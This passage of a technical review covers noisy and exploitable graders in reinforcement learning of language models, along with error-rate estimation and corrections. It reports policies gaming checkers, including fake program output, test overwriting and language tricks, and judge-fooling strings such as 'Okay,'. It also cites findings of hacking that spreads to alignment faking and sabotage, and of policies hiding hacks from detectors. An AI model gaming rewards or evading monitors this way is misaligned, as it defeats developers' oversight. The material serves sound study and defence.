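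The prediction assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds, each update is small and the errors are random. Cai and colleagues also assume random errors, but point out that real graders' errors may not be random, for instance when certain phrases make a judge more likely to accept a response.

It also assumes no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Errors weaken the effect of the reward, so they lower the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

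To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python tasks, without a KL penalty, and reversed the verdicts of the tests at chosen rates. The starting model solved 12.8% of held-out tasks at the first attempt. The table gives the average of five runs after 1,410 steps:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
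| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Learning went in the predicted direction in every setting. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They cite a theoretical result that, late in training, the remaining mistakes disappear faster when the grader makes no false negatives, but this seems to support the opposite conclusion.

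The division by the standard deviation is a better explanation. If the policy solves a task 12.8% of the time and responses are sampled in groups of eight, as in the experiment, a grader that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, so a correct response that receives one stands out. A grader that makes only false positives gives 74% of the responses a score of 1, so the correct ones are hard to distinguish. On average, the advantage of a correct response is 0.75 higher than that of a wrong one with the false negatives and 0.60 higher with the false positives. On a task that the policy nearly always solves, the gap is larger with false positives. Random false positives are therefore worse mainly on hard tasks, where most responses are wrong.

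### How much random error a policy tolerates

The best-known evidence that training tolerates random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems scored 1 and every correct one scored 0. With 40% of problems reversed, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the policy's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and training failed.

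Much of that rise probably reflects ability the model already had. In another run, Lv and colleagues didn't check the answers and instead gave the policy 0.025 points for each appearance of one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a maximum of 1. Its score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit. A reward that ignores the answer can't teach a model which answers are right, so the 72.0% is weak evidence of how well a policy learns something new from noisy rewards.

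Other models and setups have been less tolerant of reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weaker reasoning.

It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or single responses. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Plesner and colleagues (2026) on coding tasks. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected individual reversals to do little more than slow training.

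The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why errors in individual verdicts can affect training more than reversals of a whole group. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversing every verdict leaves eight equal scores, so the group produces no update. If the grader instead reverses each verdict independently with a probability of 10%, at least one wrong response scores 1 in 57% of such groups. If only one does, its advantage is +2.65.

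Gupta and Joshi also describe work by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. The runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

The damage can extend beyond the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai's team trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics with uncorrected errors in the reward, the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

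Graders used in practice don't always behave as J predicts. Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model was only slightly better than the one trained at 75%, but clearly better than the one trained at 65%. If errors were equally common in both directions, J would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the theory would predict that all three policies learn, at different speeds.

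Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite is harder to reconcile with the theory. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than its starting point, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An accuracy of 81% would correspond to a J of about 0.6, which should have been more than enough for the policy to improve. It probably got worse because the judges' errors weren't random.

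### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer to a question causes a systematic error even if the checker works perfectly. The false-negative rate on that question is 1, so J is negative there if the policy sometimes gives the stored wrong answer. This can happen even when J for the whole dataset is close to 1.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes. They had removed any answers that turned out to be correct. The resulting policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct references, and no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

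When given several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong references also solved fewer problems than the starting model. Its responses were shorter too. Zhu and Kang suggest that training reinforced the model's existing mistakes instead of leading it to explore correct methods. Training on references drawn at random from the integers 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's.

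Zhu and Kang object that Lv's random reversals don't resemble the errors of a rule-based checker, which gives the same verdict every time. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between their conclusion and Plesner's more optimistic one. Random errors favour no particular answer, so they largely cancel out over many responses, but a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake each time the question comes up.

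The measured losses differ less than the conclusions suggest. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, 10% wrong references lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points over five benchmarks, and 50% lowered the MATH-500 score by a little over 3 points. In experiments by Plesner's team, reversing 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, and in those by Lv's team, reversing 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but "destructive" seems too strong for a dataset with a few per cent of wrong references.

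Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 database-query tasks, most of which contained human errors. Five models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5 to 12 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Errors the policy can trigger

To see what exploitable errors do, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker. The tasks were sums of three to six decimal numbers. In some runs the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. In others it made random errors, accepted answers that were roughly right, or rejected correct answers in a common format. The table shows how often the trained policies gave the correct answer:

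| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

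The starting models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time, so the "python" checker destroyed almost all of their ability. With the "Certainly" checker they improved, but progress stopped early.

The difference comes from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Responses that opened with "Certainly" typically went on to solve the sum properly. Once every response contained the word, they all scored 1, so there was nothing left to learn from. To use "python", the policy wrote a short program and then made up its output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 as the output of a program for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, when the answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this routine, and the policy stopped working out the sum.

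Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the perfect checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. For example, if two responses in a group of four are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33.

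They then ran about 60 more experiments, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of starting responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The rule they draw from this uses two facts about the starting model: how often it already produces the trigger, and whether the trigger tends to come with correct answers. A common trigger that comes with wrong answers leads to collapse, as with "reason step by", where the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over. A rarer trigger that comes with wrong answers tends to die out, because the policy learns to solve the task without it. A trigger that comes with correct answers usually leads to a plateau,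 even if it is rare at first, because it spreads along with the correct method.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule as a product of the two numbers. Egashira and colleagues don't multiply them. A product wouldn't fit these four runs, because it is furthest from zero for "to the result", which did much less harm than "reason step by".

A trigger also has to earn a reward often enough for the policy to exploit it. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was close to ideal with a slight delay. At that rate, the trigger probably stops being worth using once the policy solves more than half the sums correctly. When "python" earned a reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. The Qwen policy began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps.

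These experiments also show why J, measured before training, can mislead. The starting models rarely wrote "python", so few wrong answers passed and J was close to 1, yet the policy collapsed. With a checker that rejected everything written in English, J was close to zero at first, but both policies learned to avoid rejection and improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

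A checker that makes fewer errors can train a worse policy. This happened when a checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

These results all come from short arithmetic tasks with planted errors, though the three outcomes were stable across random seeds and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They fit the earlier results with natural graders, where shortcuts spread if they worked on every task but isolated errors didn't.

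The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker did it no harm.

### Random rewards that seemed to work

When Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from it. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition more recent than the model.

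Shao's team attribute the gains to clipping. With a typical clipping range of 0.2, a token stops contributing to an upward update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches this limit at 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping can limit only decreases in its probability. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write code while reasoning about mathematics, and Shao's team argue that training strengthened this tendency.

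Other results suggest that code use is not the full explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that correct rewards make Qwen models use less code on mathematics. It also finds that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although Llama reasons differently from Qwen. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal.

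*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contaminated benchmarks. If a model saw the test problems before this stage of training, any change that makes it more confident may help it recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi report a test of this in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

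The third explanation is that a strong enough model benefits from almost any reward. Its supporters found that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's data can't explain. But random rewards don't reliably help even Qwen models. In Rad's experiment with a J of zero, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on coding tasks, even with clipping on. Lv's run on the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards reversed for 50% of questions, failed on MATH-500 itself.

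The explanations can all be partly right, since clipping may sharpen a model's recall as well as its reasoning. Sharpening alone can have a large effect. In Egashira's experiments, sampling from the untrained Qwen model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which makes it pick its most likely tokens more often, raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

Of the explanations for the MATH-500 gains, contamination has the most direct evidence, but the studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so no single comparison settles the question. The doubt extends well beyond studies of random rewards, because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. To guard against this problem, a developer can train a second policy with random rewards and compare the two policies on a benchmark newer than the model.

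### From one hack to other behaviour

A policy can learn hacks before reinforcement learning starts, because developers often first train it to imitate another model's responses, which may contain them. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding tasks in which the policy could overwrite the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that only 1.2% of the imitated responses contained a hack. Two of the six models trained on them still began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off.

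Imitation probably matters because it makes the trigger more common at the start, which is one of the two factors in Egashira's rule. If a policy hacked 1.2% of the time, about 9% of its groups of eight would contain a hack, so a run with hundreds of groups per step would reward dozens of hacks before the first update. But both models that began hacking after imitation were Qwen models, while Llama 3.1 8B and the others hacked little or not at all, so exposure to hacks isn't enough on its own to make a model adopt them.

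Hacking can also return after it seems to have stopped. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed, and it stopped making them. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when solving tasks legitimately earned little reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

More capable agents may investigate the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind an attack on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the grader in their evaluation worked.

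Learning to hack rewards can change behaviour unrelated to the original task. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to them. The model learned to hack, as expected. It also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded.

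Ordinary safety training in a chat format made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. More varied safety training and preventing the hacks both helped.

The researchers also tested a simpler measure, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked, but it mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible reason is that a model learns to act like a system that breaks rules only when its hacking goes against its instructions. The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose environments that allowed them, so the experiment shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

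## Measuring and repairing a reward during training

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the grader's faults or knew about them in advance. A developer with a new grader has to find its faults, and the first step is to measure how often the grader makes mistakes on the policy's own responses.

### Estimating the error rates

Before training, the developer draws one response from the policy for each of 200 randomly chosen tasks. A source more trustworthy than the grader then labels each response right or wrong. It might be a person, a much stronger model or a stricter test suite. Suppose the counts are:

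| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong responses | 6 | 114 | 120 |

The false-negative rate is 12/80, or 15%, and the false-positive rate is 6/120, or 5%. J is therefore 0.80. Because the counts are small, each rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small counts:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

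Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of responses behind it, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 120, the false-positive rate lies between 2.3% and 10.5%. With p = 0.15 and n = 80, the false-negative rate lies between 8.8% and 24.4%. Combining the two intervals gives a J between about 0.69 and 0.87. The developer should also reread the 18 responses on which the two sources disagree, because the trusted source may be wrong.

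Eight responses to each of 25 tasks would also make 200, but they would carry much less information. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within a group of eight, though the difficulty of the shared task may explain part of it. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, 200 responses with that correlation carry as much information as about 42 independent ones.

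The estimate is also imprecise if the policy rarely succeeds. If only 10 of the 200 responses are correct and the grader rejects two of them, the interval for the false-negative rate runs from 6% to 51%.

A verifier's error rates can mislead when they are calculated as shares of all responses. Cai and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The paper divides these counts by all 500 responses, which gives the judge a false positive rate of 33.6%. But if the model solved about 52% of the problems, as it did in the paper's benchmark tests, only about 240 responses were wrong, and the judge accepted 70% of them. It also rejected about 31% of the right responses, so it accepted right and wrong responses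 at nearly the same rate. Its J is therefore roughly zero, compared with 0.8 for the checker.

The training results fit this estimate. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with rule-based rewards, but only to 29.6% with a language-model judge.

### Probing the grader

A random sample can miss an exploit that the policy seldom produces at first. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong responses, a sample of 120 wrong responses has a 30% chance of containing none that the grader accepts. In a run with 512 responses per step, half of them wrong, training would still reward two or three wrong responses per step.

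The developer should therefore also submit responses written to mislead the grader, such as an empty response, a lone colon, a generic opener or an instruction to the grader. Correct answers in unusual formats, units or languages test whether the grader rejects responses it should accept.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for misleading responses. Its program uses the judge's own next-token probabilities to generate likely openings of one to seven tokens, then keeps those that change the verdict from "no" to "yes". The strings are fairly ordinary text, so a policy might write them. Qwen3-30B, for example, accepted "Okay," as a complete response to 85% of the MATH problems tested.

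The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string in the collection fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. This is a worst case, because the string replaced the whole response and only one of hundreds of strings had to succeed. When Li and colleagues added the strings to real but wrong solutions, the average success rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and 27.5% and 58.1% for two Llama-based judges.

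A grader that does well against such probes may still be vulnerable to reward hacking during training. The probes fooled the specialised judge General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset, but reward hacking occurred when that judge supplied the reward.

### Tracking a trusted score

Error rates measured before training go out of date as the policy changes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of the right solutions in both cases, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

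Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while stronger ones reason consistently from an early mistake, so their wrong solutions look well argued. The judges also rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, often because they first worked out their own answer and got it wrong. A developer who introduces harder tasks as the policy improves could therefore see both error rates rise.

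This comparison used different models rather than one policy at different stages of training, and a reference answer would have made the judge's task easier. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in graders with reference answers as a hypothesis. That possibility is still a good reason to repeat the measurement, since the labels cost little compared with the training run.

Egashira and colleagues had a perfect checker, so they could compute the true reward and both error rates at every step from the 256 responses already generated for training. Most developers can get a trusted score only for a random sample, perhaps every 50 or 100 steps. If the grader's score keeps rising while the trusted score is flat or falling, the policy has probably found an exploit. If both level off, the tasks may be too hard, or the grader may be rejecting too many right answers, and the new error rates help distinguish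 the two.

The trusted score should stay out of the reward while it serves as a measurement, because otherwise the policy can learn to exploit it too.

### Correcting the update

If a grader's errors are close to random, the developer can adjust the update instead of replacing the grader. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The backward correction needs both error rates and reverses their effect on the average reward:

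corrected reward = (grader's reward − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. An accepted response gets (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.14. The grader accepts right responses 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. The average for wrong responses is 0, so both averages match the true reward. The weakness of this method is that dividing by a small J amplifies random variation in the rewards. A J of 0.1 would multiply it by ten.

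The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted responses a weight equal to that rate, here 0.2, and rejected responses a weight equal to the rate minus one, here −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right responses and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. The update makes wrong responses less likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, right responses become more likely. On average, the update points in the same direction as one from a perfect grader, scaled by J.

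A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 500 of a step's 1,024 responses and rejects the other 524. The developer sends a random tenth of the rejected responses, about 52, to a small judge such as TinyV. If the judge accepts 12 of them, about 120 of the 524 rejected responses were right, and the estimated rate is 120 / (120 + 500), or 19%. The method assumes that the accepted responses are right, which is reasonable for most mathematics checkers. Cai and colleagues average the estimate over successive steps to smooth it.

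Neither correction works with ordinary GRPO, because it computes the same advantages whichever two values the reward takes. The optimiser therefore has to use the corrected values with a fixed scale.

Both methods did well under artificial noise that varied with the format of the response. Training on uncorrected rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. (Gupta and Joshi quote 20.4% for the uncorrected run.)

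The corrections probably contribute less than these gains suggest. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so uncorrected training should have been slow but not harmful. The default backward correction also subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, which cancels the false-positive rate and leaves only the division by J. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a learning-rate change. A fairer test would apply the same fixed scaling to the uncorrected rewards.

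The improvement was smaller with real graders. Adding TinyV's rechecks and the forward correction to a rule-based checker raised the average by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. According to Gupta and Joshi, some of the wrong answers in that kind of calibration data were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes. If so, the estimated false-positive rates could be too low.

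The corrections assume that one pair of noise rates describes every task and response. Wrong reference answers break that assumption, and Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such data even with the true noise rates. There is also little reason to expect the correction to stop an exploit, because every accepted response gets the same corrected value, so a successful hack is rewarded as much as a right answer.

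### Stopping an exploit

Fixing an exploit requires changing the grader. One option for a judge is hardening, which means fine-tuning it on responses that have fooled it. Li and colleagues used 10,000 examples per judge. Half were right answers in untidy formats, and the other half were a mix of misleading strings and realistic wrong answers. Without the right answers, a judge could learn to reject everything unusual.

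This is the experiment mentioned earlier in which hardening prevented every collapse on MATH. On GSM8K, it reduced collapses from three in ten to none. The policies trained with the hardened judge also got more answers right, 19.0% compared with 15.4%.

When hardening one judge, Omni-Judge, against strings that fool it, the variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues tested the judge on strings found by attacking other model families. Before hardening, on 30% of questions, at least one string fooled it. The rate was 32% after fine-tuning on an unsorted sample of known strings, but 10% after fine-tuning on a sample balanced across nine types of string. A developer who finds a new exploit should collect several variants before retraining the judge, then run a fresh search, because earlier searches found new strings that fooled hardened judges.

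The other option is to replace the faulty grader with a trusted one on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted errors. When they used the perfect checker on one step in ten, runs that would have levelled off early were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed still did so, but more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

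Even when the method worked, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, but it also learned to solve the sum. With the trigger present, the faulty checker gave every response the same score, so the policy learned only on the steps that used the perfect checker, which explains the delay.

Intervening this often is expensive. Half of the responses in the *DeepSeek-R1* run would be 2.65 million, which would cost $2.65 million to label at a dollar per human label. So the trusted grader would have to be a program or a strong model, and it would have to resist hacking, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do. Pausing the run to repair the original grader will often be cheaper if the developer notices the problem soon enough.

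### Detecting hacks

A widening gap between the two scores shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the responses responsible. Reading a few dozen high-scoring responses often reveals an exploit that works on every task. Rarer exploits in long agent runs are harder to find by hand.

Automatic detectors of reward hacking are still unreliable. In a test reported by Gupta and Joshi, a language model scored 0.45 at detecting artificial hacks by coding agents, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. The score rose to 0.63 when the model compared ten runs at once, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depend on what the code means. Another detector flagged all six hacked runs in the experiment with planted bonuses for features such as self-praise. Those bonuses were large, so the result is weak evidence that the detector can find subtle biases.

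If a detector of bad reasoning becomes part of the reward, the policy can earn more by hacking without revealing it in its reasoning, so training may teach it to hide the hack instead of giving it up. Using the detector only to alert the developer, who then stops the run and fixes the grader, creates much less pressure to hide hacks.

Some detectors use the policy's internal activations instead of its text. Gupta and Joshi's detector looks for a direction associated with shortcuts, which they found by comparing pairs of sentences. Reducing the advantage of responses that scored high on this direction cut Phi-4-mini's hacking from 99.9% of responses to 24.9% and raised the share of coding tasks it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the direction only while the model wrote its responses left hacking at 72.3%. The experiment covered a single exploit, and a policy trained for longer might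 learn hacks that the detector doesn't recognise.

### What a report of results should contain

Readers need much of the same information to judge a published training result. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol in which researchers first identify the exact grader, its version and its settings. Researchers then report both error rates, with intervals, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. They also report the results of adversarial probes, and a trusted score alongside the training reward.

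Results should cover more than one model family, because hacking and the response to noisy rewards both vary between them. They should also come from several runs. In Li's experiment, half of the MATH runs with the unhardened judge collapsed, so a single run would have had an even chance of showing no problem.

Two baselines that are easy to run, random rewards and a reward for the answer's format alone, help show whether the model learned anything from the reward being tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 with correct rewards is much less impressive when compared with its gain from random rewards. At least one benchmark should be newer than the model.

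Under the protocol, the report should also include scores for both the final checkpoint and the best one, since performance can collapse after the best checkpoint. Accuracy over several attempts can show that a policy has become more consistent but solves fewer problems overall, and results for individual problems can show losses that don't appear in the average. The report should name the grader used for the final evaluation, which should not be the judge that supplied the reward.

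## Biases that remain when every verdict is correct

A grader that passed all of these checks and never made a mistake could still train habits that its developer didn't want, because its verdicts cover only whether an answer is right. The developer also decides, often without thinking about it, how many points an honest "I don't know" earns, how much a long response counts relative to a short one, and which skills get training tasks.

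### Why guessing pays

Most checkers give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to an obscure question: one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four admissions that it doesn't know. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages the admissions as much as the errors.

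Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

To make answering pay only above some confidence t, the developer chooses k so that this average is zero when p = t. That gives k = t / (1 − t), a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

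With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the lucky guess above scores 1, the three wrong guesses score −3 each and the four admissions of ignorance score 0. The lucky guess then gets an advantage of +1.26, each wrong guess −1.26 and each admission +0.63. Training still reinforces the lucky guess, but it now favours admitting ignorance over guessing wrong, and guesses that are right only a quarter of the time score −2 on average.

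Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into benchmark instructions, so that the same model can answer freely when mistakes carry no penalty and cautiously when each one loses nine points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a judge that might still score a made-up answer above an admission of not knowing. They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that bluff. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

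The model already guesses before reinforcement learning begins. Birthdays follow no pattern it could learn, so it can easily get one wrong if it saw it only once in its training text. By Kalai and colleagues' theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. A right-or-wrong reward then gives it no reason to stop. The argument is theoretical, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model with a penalty for wrong answers to see how many inventions it would prevent.

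### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did run a training experiment, with a different remedy. Their policy answers and then states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. The reward, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is:

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, or 0.49 on average. A stated confidence of 1 scores 1 or −1, which averages only 0.40. When the stated confidence equals the true chance p of being right, the average score is p², so the reward favors answers that are more likely to be right as well as accurate confidence.

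Other scoring rules can backfire. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for misplaced confidence. Under this rule, a policy that has a 50% chance of being correct and reports that confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report a confidence of 0, which scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the policy often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained policies on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

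| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: starting model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
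| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The error of 0.37 is what a policy would get by reporting 100% confidence in every answer while being right 63% of the time. Ordinary training lowered the error on the subject it used, but probably only because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was always too high. On other subjects, where accuracy rose less, calibration got worse.

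Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA policy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The policy trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary policy's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA (0.07) and equally well on mathematics (0.10), but it requires a second model as large as the first.

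This reward doesn't teach a policy to decline. Since p² is never negative, the policy has no reason to withhold even a hopeless guess if it states a low enough confidence, so someone else has to decide which answers to ignore. The errors of 0.21 and 0.25 on other subjects are also too large for users to rely on the stated confidence. In their paper two months later, Kalai and colleagues preferred a policy that declines to answer below a stated threshold. A developer can test such a policy by checking its accuracy at several thresholds, and users don't see answers such as a birthday guess with a stated confidence of 1/365.

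### Long wrong answers

GRPO itself introduces a bias because it divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In a group of eight with two right answers, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.0029 per token over 200 tokens and −0.00029 over 2,000. Suppose two wrong responses are identical for 199 tokens, then one stops and the other continues to 2,000. The update penalises stopping ten times as heavily as continuing, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

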